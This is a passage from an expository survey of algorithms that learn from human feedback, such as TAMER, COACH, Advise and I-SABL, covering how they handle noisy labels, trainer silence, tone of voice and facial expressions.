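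The larger reward, given by the +4 button, used a much longer trace than the ordinary buttons. An action lost half its credit in about half a second at the ordinary buttons' λ of 0.95, but kept about 70% of it after two minutes at the +4 button's λ of 0.9999. One press of the +4 button could therefore reinforce the whole approach to the cylinder.

TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two taught in stages, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one scenario, the researchers used many rapid presses to teach it to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this with a single press, it moved forward. The press was worth less than TAMER had predicted, so its prediction for staying still fell, just as the murmur lowered the robot dog's prediction for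 a full sit.

The researchers built this scenario to expose the fault, and their trainer deliberately gave the kind of feedback that COACH handles well. Someone used to TAMER might have kept the praise equally strong throughout. The demonstration shows that a skilled trainer can teach quickly with COACH, but it doesn't show how well most people would do.

The TurtleBot relied on image features that the researchers had chosen by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced these with a neural network. The resulting system, Deep COACH, learned tasks in Minecraft from raw images and 10 to 15 minutes of positive and negative signals. As in Deep TAMER, the researchers trained part of the network on images beforehand and then left it fixed. They also stored short stretches of experience, each ending in a piece of feedback,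 and reused them for many updates.

Reusing old feedback conflicts with the idea that feedback depends on the learner's current skill. If the dog's program replays last week's "Good dog!" for a half-sit, it strengthens an action that the trainer would now ignore. Deep COACH adjusts for the change in the action's probability, so if the learner once chose it 20% of the time and now chooses it 60% of the time, the stored gradient counts three times as much. But this doesn't change the praise itself, which still reflects the trainer's opinion of the learner when it was less skilled.

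### Is praise a payment or a message?

The design of COACH also drew on research into what trainers mean by a reward. Parents who give a toddler a sticker for using the toilet might expect her to want another sticker, or to understand that she has done the right thing. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tried to distinguish these explanations using positive circuits, which are loops of actions that yield net reward. A trainer who uses rewards as incentives should avoid creating such a loop, but it does no harm if the trainer is only marking actions as right or wrong.

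The task took place in a yard of nine tiles. A virtual dog had to walk up one side and along the top to the house without entering the garden, which filled the other four tiles. The dog could also loop along part of the path and back through the garden. If a trainer praises each of the loop's four good steps with 0.5 and scolds each of the two bad ones with −0.5, the dog gains 1 point per lap.

In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs take one step and rated each step on a slider from shock (−1) to treats (1). For 36 of the 39, the ratings around this loop had a positive total, with an average of 1.20. Participants apparently knew that a dog would find the loop worthwhile, since 35 said it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. Only one person gave feedback that would suit a learner trying to maximise its rewards.

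In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that improved over several days regardless of what they did. On the eighth and last day, the dog walked the loop, and 24 of them still gave it a positive total reward. Rewards for correct steps had declined but not disappeared.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reanalysed these two experiments and added several others, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In one of the added experiments, 40 people used a slider labelled only with physical rewards and punishments, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 used one labelled only with verbal ones, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Feedback from 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second contained at least one profitable loop. People used simulated biscuits and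 simulated praise in much the same way, though nobody in these studies praised or scolded a dog aloud.

### What trainers did when learners exploited their rewards

The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used virtual learners that actually learned. Participants pressed one of five buttons after each step, for up to ten steps a day over ten game days. Two of the six kinds of learner treated a reward as evidence that an action was correct. The other four tried to maximise their total reward, some by planning ahead and some by trial and error. In the third experiment, the learner was a four-year-old boy, Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

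People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they reliably taught the whole task only to the learners that treated rewards as evidence. The others lingered on the path because they earned praise there. People had the least success with the planners, which were the best at maximising reward. All six kinds of learner could learn the whole task, however, from simulated trainers that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished entering the garden or walking backward on the path.

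Trainers didn't reduce their praise for correct steps when a learner exploited it. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more praise to the planners than to the trial-and-error learners. Ho and colleagues concluded that people are strongly inclined to use rewards as messages, even when this isn't working.

That seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's maze experiment, in which trainers of far-sighted robots gave more criticism than praise. But Ho and colleagues analysed feedback for the correct steps leading up to the goal, which would not show whether trainers had begun to punish wrong steps more harshly. In both studies, any adjustment people made was too small for most of the learners to succeed. People had at most 100 chances to respond in the dog and child experiments, so these cannot show whether longer experience would change their habits.

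Research on punishment suggests that people also expect others to read feedback as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveyed the same message. A reprimand is a harmless punishment in this sense, since it punishes the listener mainly by expressing disapproval.

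### How well does the advantage fit?

If praise is a message, it might mean "that was correct" or "that was better than usual". The COACH algorithm is based on the second meaning. People can keep track of a learner's skill. In Ho and colleagues' second experiment, participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its actual ability at 0.95 on average. Their ratings of its improvement were much less accurate in the 2019 analysis, with a correlation of 0.44, though the 2015 paper reported 0.85.

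But their praise did not fade as far as the advantage would. In a longer version of this experiment, 41 people watched a dog perform perfectly for seven days in a row. Their rewards for correct steps declined steadily but were still clearly above zero at the end, when the advantage would have been zero. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that simple right-or-wrong marking doesn't explain the decline either.

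Trainers also differ in what they reward. In the 2019 analysis of the first experiment, 15 of the 39 people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one that took the dog away from the house. Most of them had mentioned the house when asked to describe the task, so they had not misunderstood it. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first. If COACH received equal praise for steps in both directions, it would not learn to move toward the house. Zhang and colleagues, whose GUIDE system learned from 50 people, noted that researchers know little about how such differences affect training.

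Encouragement causes little trouble for COACH if the trainer gives it equally for every action. Suppose a dog sits 90% of the time and half-sits 10% of the time, and earns +1 either way. With a learning rate of 0.5, each full sit raises the preference for a full sit by 0.05, and each half-sit lowers it by 0.45. Over ten actions, the changes come to 9 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.45 = 0. They cancel only on average, and only if the learner sometimes takes the less likely action. Deep COACH always takes the most likely action so that trainers can see what it has learned. Constant encouragement will therefore reinforce whatever it is already doing.

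COACH strengthens any action that receives praise, so a kind word after a failure strengthens the action that failed. People don't always interpret praise as approval. Ho and colleagues cite experiments by Meyer and others in which learners who thought the teacher already knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. COACH cannot make such an inference.

Long traces can also bring back positive circuits if a trainer gives plain praise instead of the advantage. The traces credit each action with later feedback, so λ works like a discount factor.

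In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy with three types of feedback: task rewards, right-or-wrong judgements and the advantage. COACH leaves the task's discount factor out of its updates, so the tenth step of an attempt counts as much as the first. Their version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by the discount factor once for every step taken so far.

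E-COACH provably converges with all three types of feedback if the feedback is perfectly consistent. But for right-or-wrong judgements, the proof adds up praise over infinitely many steps, so it doesn't rule out positive circuits in a task that ends at a goal.

The advantage reading remains influential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, presents it as the reason for COACH's design and extends it to signals that a program generates for itself. If such a signal measures progress relative to the learner's current ability, it will shrink as the learner improves, so a designer should not treat it as a fixed reward. Newer evidence from human trainers is less specific. Ji and Chen suspected in 2025 that GUIDE's trainers raised their standards as the program improved, which would make their feedback policy-dependent, but the recordings are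 not enough to tell whether they did.

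## How can a learner cope with mistaken or missing feedback?

TAMER and COACH assume different things about what praise means, but both treat each piece of feedback as the trainer's real opinion. If the trainer presses the wrong button, or a recogniser mistakes praise for a reprimand, both algorithms learn from the error as strongly as they would from correct feedback. A learner can instead treat feedback as evidence that may be wrong.

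### Labels that may be wrong

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, proposed an algorithm called Advise, which treats each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", on the action the learner has just taken. They assumed that the trainer knows the right answer, but that noise in the channel sometimes reverses her label. Let C be the chance that a label is right, and D the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given state. If the action was as likely as not to be right beforehand, and each label errs independently, then

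probability that the action is right = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

Suppose that C is 0.8 and the trainer has approved of the left door three times and disapproved once, so D is 2. The probability that the left door is correct is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. One more disapproval would reduce it to 0.8. If C were 0.5, the labels would carry no information, and the probability would stay at 0.5 whatever the trainer did.

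Advise also learns from environmental reward. It uses a version of Q-learning that tracks how uncertain each Q-value is to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. The program multiplies this probability by the one from the labels, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the probabilities for the right and left doors are 0.7 and 0.3 from the robot's own experience, and 0.06 and 0.94 from the labels, the products are 0.04 and 0.28, and the robot goes left 87% of the time.

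Because the labels never enter the reward, the learner cannot accumulate reward from praise by repeating a loop of actions. One of the paper's reviewers, in comments published by NeurIPS, objected that counting labels still turns them into values. D is a number, but it measures the strength of the evidence. Five "right" labels make the learner surer of an action without making the action worth five times as much. Silence leaves D unchanged, so a trainer can stop praising a mastered action without harm. However, any praise she gave a half-sit before raising her standards also stays in the count.

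Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A program gave the feedback, using correct answers a person had entered beforehand, so the researchers could control how often it responded and how often it was wrong. They compared Advise with three methods from the TAMER+RL experiments. The table gives the results for Pac-Man over 300 games, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible.

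| Feedback | Advise | Added when choosing an action | Sometimes chooses the action | Added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always right | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Every action, right 55% of the time | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| One action in ten, always right | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Half of all actions, right 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |

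(The paper's table appears to swap the settings for the two middle conditions. The rows here follow its headings and text.)

Advise's main advantage was that nearly worthless feedback did it almost no harm. The test also favored Advise, because the researchers gave it the true value of C but tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and did not retune them. When the true C was 0.8, giving Advise an estimate of 0.55 made it learn as if it had almost no feedback. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warned that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare.

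### When a recogniser adds its own mistakes

A voice-trained robot can receive a wrong label because the trainer misjudges the action or because the program misclassifies her voice. People make few mistakes when they give feedback with keys on a simple task. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), volunteers gave the wrong signal about 8.5% of the time and paid online workers about 3.4%. One participant said that they "kept getting mixed up at first and hitting the wrong buttons".

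Suppose that a trainer and a classifier are each right 90% of the time and err independently. The robot receives the right label if both are right, or if both are wrong and the two errors cancel:

C = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

When D is 2, the classifier's mistakes lower the probability that the action is right from 0.99 to 0.95. The robot can make up the difference with a few more labels.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, however, because a trainer's voice changes when she is frustrated. Suppose that a fifth of her feedback comes when she is frustrated. When she is calm, she and the classifier are each right 97.5% of the time. When she is frustrated, she reacts hastily and her strained voice no longer resembles the classifier's training recordings, so each is right only 60% of the time. Both still average 90%, but C is now 0.95 for calm feedback and 0.52 for frustrated feedback.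 A robot that uses 0.82 throughout will give far too much weight to the frustrated labels, which are barely better than chance, and it will receive many of them for the actions it keeps getting wrong.

A frustrated trainer may say "no, no, no", which Advise would count as three independent labels. Loftin and colleagues noted that frustration can produce repeated or stronger signals that carry little extra information about the action. Their learners used only the last signal after each action, so trainers could also correct a mistaken signal by giving another.

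A classifier may also recognise reprimands better than praise, as Kismet's did, and a single value of C hides this difference. Suppose it labels 95% of reprimands and 75% of praise correctly, and mistakes the rest of each for the other. If the trainer makes no mistakes and the action had an even chance of being right, a "praise" label makes it 94% likely to be right (0.75 / 0.80), while a "reprimand" label makes it only 79% likely to be wrong (0.95 / 1.20). The average accuracy of 85% therefore understates the reliability of a "praise" label and overstates that of a "reprimand" label.

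### Policy shaping with human trainers

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the method with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move, which largely removed the problem of reaction delay. The researchers set C to 0.7, then gave the labels to a Q-learner that played 1,000 games. The table gives the learner's average score on two boards.

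| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| A program that knew one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as disapproval | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the program only because it marked moves as bad if they differed from its own strategy, even when those moves also led to a win, whereas people accepted several ways of winning. The volunteers judged recordings, so the experiment does not show how their labels would have changed if Pac-Man had responded to them.

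On average, people gave no feedback for about 30% of the moves. The learner did better if it counted these silences as approval, even when the researchers had told people that silence would mean disapproval. This doesn't necessarily show that people naturally use silence to mean "fine". Cederborg and colleagues found that labelling every move in the videos "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad", since the recorded play was much better than random. In a task where the learner mostly fails, counting silence as approval could do harm.

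Advise keeps a separate count for every state, which suits a small grid. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so D would rarely exceed 1. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that can generalise between similar states and treats the true label as unknown. They tested it only in simulation, where on average it matched or beat the methods they compared it with.

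### What does a trainer's silence mean?

Some dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and ignore mistakes, so the absence of a treat tells the dog that it was wrong. Other trainers speak up only when something goes wrong. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), two algorithms take these habits into account. The first, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer with three numbers:

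- ε, the chance that she misjudges an action
- μ⁺, the chance that she stays silent after an action she considers correct
- μ⁻, the chance that she stays silent after an action she considers wrong

The chance of silence is then

after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
after a wrong action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A trainer who mostly gives praise might have ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. She is then silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. If an action had a 50% chance of being correct, her silence lowers that probability to 14%. For a trainer who mostly reprimands, the two values of μ are swapped, and silence raises the probability to 86%. If the two values are equal, silence carries no information and SABL ignores it, as Advise does.

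SABL needs to know the trainer's habits in advance. The second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), works them out during training. Once explicit feedback has established the correct action in some situations, the program can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after correct or incorrect actions there, and use the answer to interpret her silence elsewhere. For each action in a situation, it calculates

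score = α × (praises − reprimands) + β × silences

and chooses the action with the highest score. It derives α and β from the whole training history. β is positive if silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval. A new policy changes which past actions count as correct, so the program recalculates α and β and repeats the process until the policy stops changing.

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online by asking people to train a cartoon dog using a keyboard. Rats approached from twelve points around a field, and for each point the dog had to learn which of four directions to run in. The first study compared SABL with a simplified TAMER-like learner, which ignored silence, and a Cobot-like learner, which scored silence as 0. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. The dog learned all twelve responses in 53% of sessions with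 SABL, 17% with the TAMER-like learner and 19% with the Cobot-like one.

SABL's success in this study did not come from interpreting silence, because the researchers had set μ⁺ and μ⁻ to the same value. The two rival programs differed from SABL in other ways, such as adding up repeated signals for the same action. The second study, which compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL, is a better test of interpreting silence. Of its 43 participants, 26 finished at least one session. I-SABL learned all twelve responses in 50% of sessions, and SABL in 23%. Both learned the first half of the task at about the same speed, before I-SABL had enough feedback to work out the trainer's habits.

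I-SABL's advantage also depends on who the trainers are. In 125 of the 227 sessions across the two studies, people mostly responded to correct actions and ignored wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, and in six they mostly responded to wrong actions. But Loftin and colleagues had recruited participants from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is common advice. In later studies with online workers, people usually responded to both correct and wrong actions in about 86% of sessions, whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, so I-SABL would have less silence to learn from with such trainers.

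A learner that makes a wrong assumption about what a trainer's silence means can do worse than one that ignores silence. In a simulation, the learner had to work out which of 192 possible grid tasks the trainer had in mind. The table shows the average number of steps it needed.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL with the right assumption | SABL ignoring silence | SABL with the opposite assumption |
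|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 68.7 | 65 | 152.8 | Failed in most runs |
| Mostly reprimands | 76.2 | 51.3 | 190.9 | Failed in most runs |

I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit signals from the simulated trainer that mostly reprimanded, because that trainer fell silent as the learner improved and I-SABL correctly interpreted the silence as approval. However, the simulated trainers generated their feedback with the same formulas that the learners used to interpret it. Real trainers sometimes change their habits. In about 7% of sessions in the first study, people mostly praised at first and later responded to mistakes as well.

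Trainers also get distracted. If I-SABL has learned that silence means approval and the trainer leaves the room, it will treat everything the robot does while she is away as correct. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) therefore treats inattentive and inaccurate trainers as separate problems, with different algorithms for each.

### Estimating how reliable a trainer is

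A program cannot measure a trainer's reliability from her consistency alone, because a trainer who is always wrong is as consistent as one who is always right. It needs to compare her feedback with something else, such as the task's own reward. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020) used this comparison in a method called REPaIR, described in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*. They pointed out that errors often depend on the situation. For example, a person who does not know how far a robot's arm can bend may give good feedback in most positions but bad feedback near the limit.

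For every combination of state, action and feedback, REPaIR records the highest total reward of any attempt in which it occurred. Suppose these records range from −20 to 80, and the robot's best attempt that included a certain praised action scored 70. The program's trust in the praise is (70 + 20) / (80 + 20) = 0.9. If the trainer had reprimanded the action instead, the trust would be 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The program keeps feedback with high trust, discards feedback with middling trust, and reverses feedback with very low trust, turning a reprimand into praise.

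The researchers added REPaIR to Advise in a simulated task of placing objects in bins, and varied the share of states that received correct feedback. When that share was 40%, the combination beat Advise alone at all ten values of C they tried. But when all the feedback was correct, REPaIR reduced the performance of two TAMER+RL methods at half or more of their settings. The researchers also tested REPaIR on a robot arm that had to grasp a cup. A camera system, not a person, gave the feedback, and the gripper completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of the positions. The robot did slightly better with REPaIR, but the differences over five runs with each method were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

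REPaIR can also make correct feedback wrong. If the robot's best attempt so far includes a pointless detour and the trainer rightly reprimands the detour, the program assigns the reprimand a trust value of 0 and turns it into praise. A better attempt without the detour would later raise that value a little.

A learner can also check a trainer by comparing her with other trainers. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to several trainers and estimates C for each during learning. The program uses its current estimates of C to work out which actions are probably best, then uses those actions to re-estimate C, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A trainer whose C is 0.3 is still useful, because the program learns to treat her praise as evidence against an action.

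In a Pac-Man game, this worked well whether the true value of C was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, though knowing the true value worked better. A program that always assumed 0.8 did badly when the assumption was wrong. The learner could also ask for feedback on the actions it was least sure about. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a learner that did this kept a virtual adult's blood sugar in the target range 88.6% of the time during training, compared with 80.4% when it asked about random actions and 60.6% without feedback. All the trainers were copies of a program with random errors added, and Erskine and colleagues left tests with people for later.

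Other recent methods try to remove bad labels or correct for them. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) filters approvals and disapprovals before they change the policy, and learned three tasks with up to 40% noise in the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies similar ideas to software that operates a computer. An automated judge uses its observations to decide whether the software has completed its task, and the learning method treats this verdict as a reward that may be wrong. The paper also describes corrections for judges that accept failures and reject successes at different rates. The same problem arises when a classifier recognises reprimands better than praise.

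### Errors that repeat

As with Nico, repetition eventually corrects random errors but makes systematic errors worse. Suppose that C is 0.8 and a trainer who has never heard of the strong charger approves of the right door five times. Advise then gives that door a 0.999 probability of being right, or odds of 1,024 to 1. The robot will mostly choose it until its own experience favours the left door by even greater odds, and further praise increases the odds needed. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a trainer who has misjudged an action once is more likely to misjudge it again.

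A classifier that always misclassifies the praise for one action, as in the example of Nico's gentlest wave, has the same effect. Adding more trainers may not help if they share a misconception. If three of four people have never heard of the strong charger, a method that relies on their agreement may rate the fourth as unreliable. REPaIR can catch errors like these, but only if the task provides a correct reward. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues noted that earlier work had shown that a learner cannot recover from a bad reward signal without additional information.

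Simulated trainers with random errors are a poor substitute for people. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) warns that its simulated noise, which mostly shifts ratings to neighbouring values, may underestimate the errors people make in practice. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of research from 2012 to 2024 on a related approach, learning from people's preferences. The review found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors. Unlike the simulated raters, the eight participants in the 2026 paper's own study often gave different ratings to attempts with similar environmental reward.

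A robot could measure some of its recogniser's systematic errors with games like the ones AIBO played, where the program can determine whether a move was good without the owner's feedback. It could count how often it misheard her praise and her reprimands, and check whether it made more mistakes after a run of failures. But the games would not reveal what she misunderstands about the task she wants to teach.

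## What do tone and facial expression add to deliberate feedback?

A trainer who presses a key or says "no" has chosen to give feedback. She may also react in ways she doesn't mean as instruction, such as saying "no" in a sharp tone or wincing when the robot hits a wall. These unintended signals are called *implicit feedback*. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes that some researchers also use the term for a trainer's silence, and others for biomagnetic signals from her body.

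Tone and facial expression could show how strongly a trainer means a word or a key press. They could also provide information after the trainer stops giving deliberate feedback, as people tend to do. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues recorded hundreds of museum visitors training a video-game character. The visitors gave more and more feedback by key press at first and then much less, but their faces were in front of the camera throughout.

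### Only "yes" and "no"

To find out what tone adds to a word, Knierim and colleagues let trainers say only "yes" or "no". In each of 14 pairs of people, the trainer watched a grid on which a robot had to pick up a nut and take it to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. Her partner secretly controlled the robot with the arrow keys, but saw an empty grid and had to work out the task from her voice. The robot took one step every 1.25 seconds and moved at random if the partner pressed nothing.

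Knierim and colleagues wanted to know how people would speak to a robot that responded to tone, but they had no such robot yet. In early trials with a robot that followed a fixed route, trainers had become less expressive. The researchers therefore used a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person controlled the robot and could respond to a sharp "no".

The trainers, however, were told that the computer was sensitive to how they spoke, and were asked to be as expressive as possible, as if talking to a two-year-old. Their prosody was therefore at least partly deliberate, although Knierim and colleagues describe prosody as an implicit signal.

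The researchers measured the pitch, loudness, energy, length and repetition of each word. Loudness was the average absolute value of the readings in the recording, and energy was the average of their squares. For example, readings of 0.2 and −0.4 give a loudness of 0.3 and an energy of 0.1. The two measures rise and fall together, so using both adds little.

"No" was significantly louder than "yes" for 13 of the 14 trainers, and the pitch of the two words differed significantly for seven. Some of the difference in loudness may come from the words themselves, since "yes" ends in a soft hiss that lowers its average. Once a program has recognised the word, the fact that "no" is usually louder adds no information. Tone adds information only if it varies from one "no" to another in a way that reflects how bad the action was.

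Knierim and colleagues looked for such a pattern by comparing tone with the advantage of each action. They calculated the advantage relative to the best possible policy, so the best action scored 0 and every worse action had a negative score. COACH instead calculates it relative to the learner's current policy. The comparison therefore tested whether tone reflects how far an action falls short of the best action, not whether it reflects the learner's improvement.

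Loudness correlated significantly with advantage for only three trainers. The correlations were weak, and one was negative (−0.25), so that trainer's emphasis tended to mislead. Pitch correlated with advantage for one trainer, length and repetition correlated with it for none, and no correlation held across the group.

Even these results may overstate how much tone adds. The researchers made the loudness of every "no" negative, so 2 became −2. If they used these signed values in the correlations, as their interpretation suggests, a trainer who said "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones in an even voice would also have produced a positive correlation.

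Trainers' experience may matter more than their expressiveness. Robots reached the goal in fewer steps when the trainer's job involved more teaching (a correlation of −0.68). Having a pet made no significant difference. The link with teaching could be a coincidence, since there were only 14 trainers and several background questions.

### Adding tone to TAMER

Knierim and colleagues then trained two versions of TAMER on recordings from the four sessions with no missing data. One version used only the words, and the other also used the tone of each word. To measure tone, the program compared the loudness, energy and pitch of each word with the trainer's ordinary voice, using a short passage she had read aloud before the game. It expressed each difference in standard deviations and averaged the three.

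Suppose that a trainer's "no" is 2 standard deviations above her baseline in loudness, 2 in energy and 0.5 in pitch. The average is 1.5, so the reward is −1.5. Designers have to handle quiet speech carefully, because a "yes" that is softer than the trainer's reading voice would have a negative average, and the program could treat it as criticism.

The researchers counted the situations in which each version had learned to choose an optimal action. The version with tone did significantly better for three of the four trainers. Its average over all four was also higher, but not significantly. Because both versions learned from recorded moves and never chose their own, the test doesn't show how trainers would respond to a robot that took their tone into account.

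Making the penalty for "no" larger than the reward for "yes" might have worked as well. Almost every trainer said "no" more loudly than "yes", so adding tone probably had that effect on average. Testing a third version, with fixed rewards of +1 for every "yes" and −1.5 for every "no", would show whether the variation in tone mattered or only the larger penalty.

### Speech during a demonstration

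People also talk while they show a robot what to do. Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding acoustic patterns of human teachers demonstrating manipulation tasks to robots*, studied people who could speak freely during a multi-step demonstration. According to Knierim and colleagues, who include Saran, the speech varied in duration and expressiveness. Rewards and errors in the demonstration seemed the most promising things to connect with prosody.

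In Knierim and colleagues' second study, one person played three Atari games for ten minutes each, again saying only "yes" or "no". The player mostly said "yes" and kept "no" for rarer events such as losing a life. The player sometimes reacted to what had just happened and sometimes anticipated what was coming, so the researchers counted the points scored from half a second before each word to half a second after it.

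The average pitch of "yes" and "no" did not differ significantly. But higher pitch tended to accompany more points when the word was "yes" and fewer when it was "no", although neither correlation was significant in Ms. Pac-Man. For this player, high pitch marked a strong reaction, whether positive or negative. A recogniser like Kismet's, which associated low pitch with prohibition, might have missed the most emphatic reprimands.

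The researchers used this pattern to improve T-REX, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX adjusts its predictions so that a stretch of play from a better demonstration earns a higher total, using the same kind of formula as Pref-GUIDE. The new version also compares stretches in which the player said the same word. It first calculates how similar their predicted totals are:

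similarity = 1 / (1 + |first total − second total|)

It then divides the result by a number that depends on the difference in pitch:

score = similarity / (offset + difference in pitch)

Training raises this score relative to the scores of pairs with different words. Suppose that the predicted totals for two stretches with "yes" are 3 and 5, so their similarity is 1/3, and that the offset is 0.5. If the player said "yes" at the same pitch both times, the score is 0.67, and equal totals would raise it to 2. If the pitches differ by 0.5, the score is 0.33, and equal totals would raise it only to 1. Matching the totals therefore raises the score more when the pitch is the same.

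| Game | Correlation of points with pitch of "yes" | Correlation of points with pitch of "no" | Score with T-REX | Score with speech added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.13 | −0.12 | 414.0 | 663.3 |
| Seaquest | 0.20 | −0.77 | 679.3 | 704.0 |
| Space Invaders | 0.37 | −0.38 | 1,235.2 | 1,781.3 |

Adding speech raised the score by 60% in Ms. Pac-Man, 4% in Seaquest and 44% in Space Invaders. But ordinary T-REX received neither the words nor the pitch, and the researchers did not test a version with the words alone, so the results do not show whether tone caused the gains. Seaquest gives some reason to doubt that it did, because the pitch of "no" matched the points most closely in that game, yet the score improved least. Each score is also the best of three training runs, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the improvements are.

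### One word with two meanings

Tone is best at separating different meanings of the same word, and limiting people to "yes" and "no" may hide this. Sanoubari, Iscen and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody for Intuitive Robotic Interface Design*, asked ten people to guide a four-legged robot around an obstacle course in whatever way felt natural, while a hidden operator listened and steered it. The participants were team members who regularly operated such robots.

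The researchers found most of the 194 spoken commands ambiguous when they read them in a transcript. Video helped, but some commands remained unclear until they heard the audio. People said "nice" to mean both "keep going" and "stop". They said it quietly and rhythmically, at a fairly level pitch, when they wanted the robot to continue, and with a pitch that stepped down when they wanted it to stop. Tone could also convey urgency. One participant calmly told the robot to turn a little to the left, then rapidly repeated "left" as it came close to hitting a cone.

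Both uses of "nice" express approval, so a program that scored the word as +1 would have missed the difference. Here tone guided the next action rather than making the reward for the last one more precise. Sanoubari and colleagues suggest that a robot could treat a reprimanding tone as punishment, but their robot did not learn, and they interpreted the recordings by ear. They did not measure how often a program, or a listener who had not seen the course, would interpret the recordings the same way.

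### A smile as a reward

A designer who uses facial expressions as feedback also has to decide what each one means. The early systems used a fixed rule. In Broekens's 2007 experiments, described by Li and colleagues, a program converted positive and negative expressions into fixed numbers and added them to the environmental reward. The trainer wore nine stickers on the face to help the program track facial movements. The robot learned significantly faster than one without this extra reward, so expressions can help if a program detects them well and the trainer uses them as the designer expects.

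Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues tried to do without stickers in *DQN-TAMER* (2018). Like the most successful method in Knox and Stone's TAMER+RL experiments, their learner chooses actions by adding predicted human reward to its Q-values, and gives that reward less weight over time. Neural networks estimate both the human reward and the Q-values, and the weight falls to 37% of its original value after 10,000 steps.

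In the main tests, a maze and a taxi game, a program simulated the trainer by giving positive feedback for moves that reduced the distance to the goal and negative feedback for the others. It responded up to two steps late, left out some of its feedback, and in some tests stopped after 30 attempts. DQN-TAMER outperformed Deep TAMER and two deep Q-learners, one without feedback and one that added feedback to the environmental reward. Adding feedback to the reward helped when the feedback was immediate, but made little difference when it was late.

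*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the overall gain as slight and questions whether such simulated feedback resembles feedback from people. People favour praise and change their standards, whereas the simulated trainer applied the same rule throughout. The simulation also included no misread expressions, so these tests cannot show how well a robot learns from a face.

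Arakawa and colleagues demonstrated learning from facial expressions separately, with a small robot car in a physical maze. A camera filmed the trainer, and a neural network sorted her expressions into eight categories. The program scored a happy face as +1, and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one as −1. It gave about 15% of the rewards the wrong sign. If those errors were random, an action that deserved +1 would earn 0.7 on average, by the formula used for Nico. The researchers said that the car learned well, but they provided a video instead of learning scores, and did not compare the car with one trained by buttons or without a trainer.

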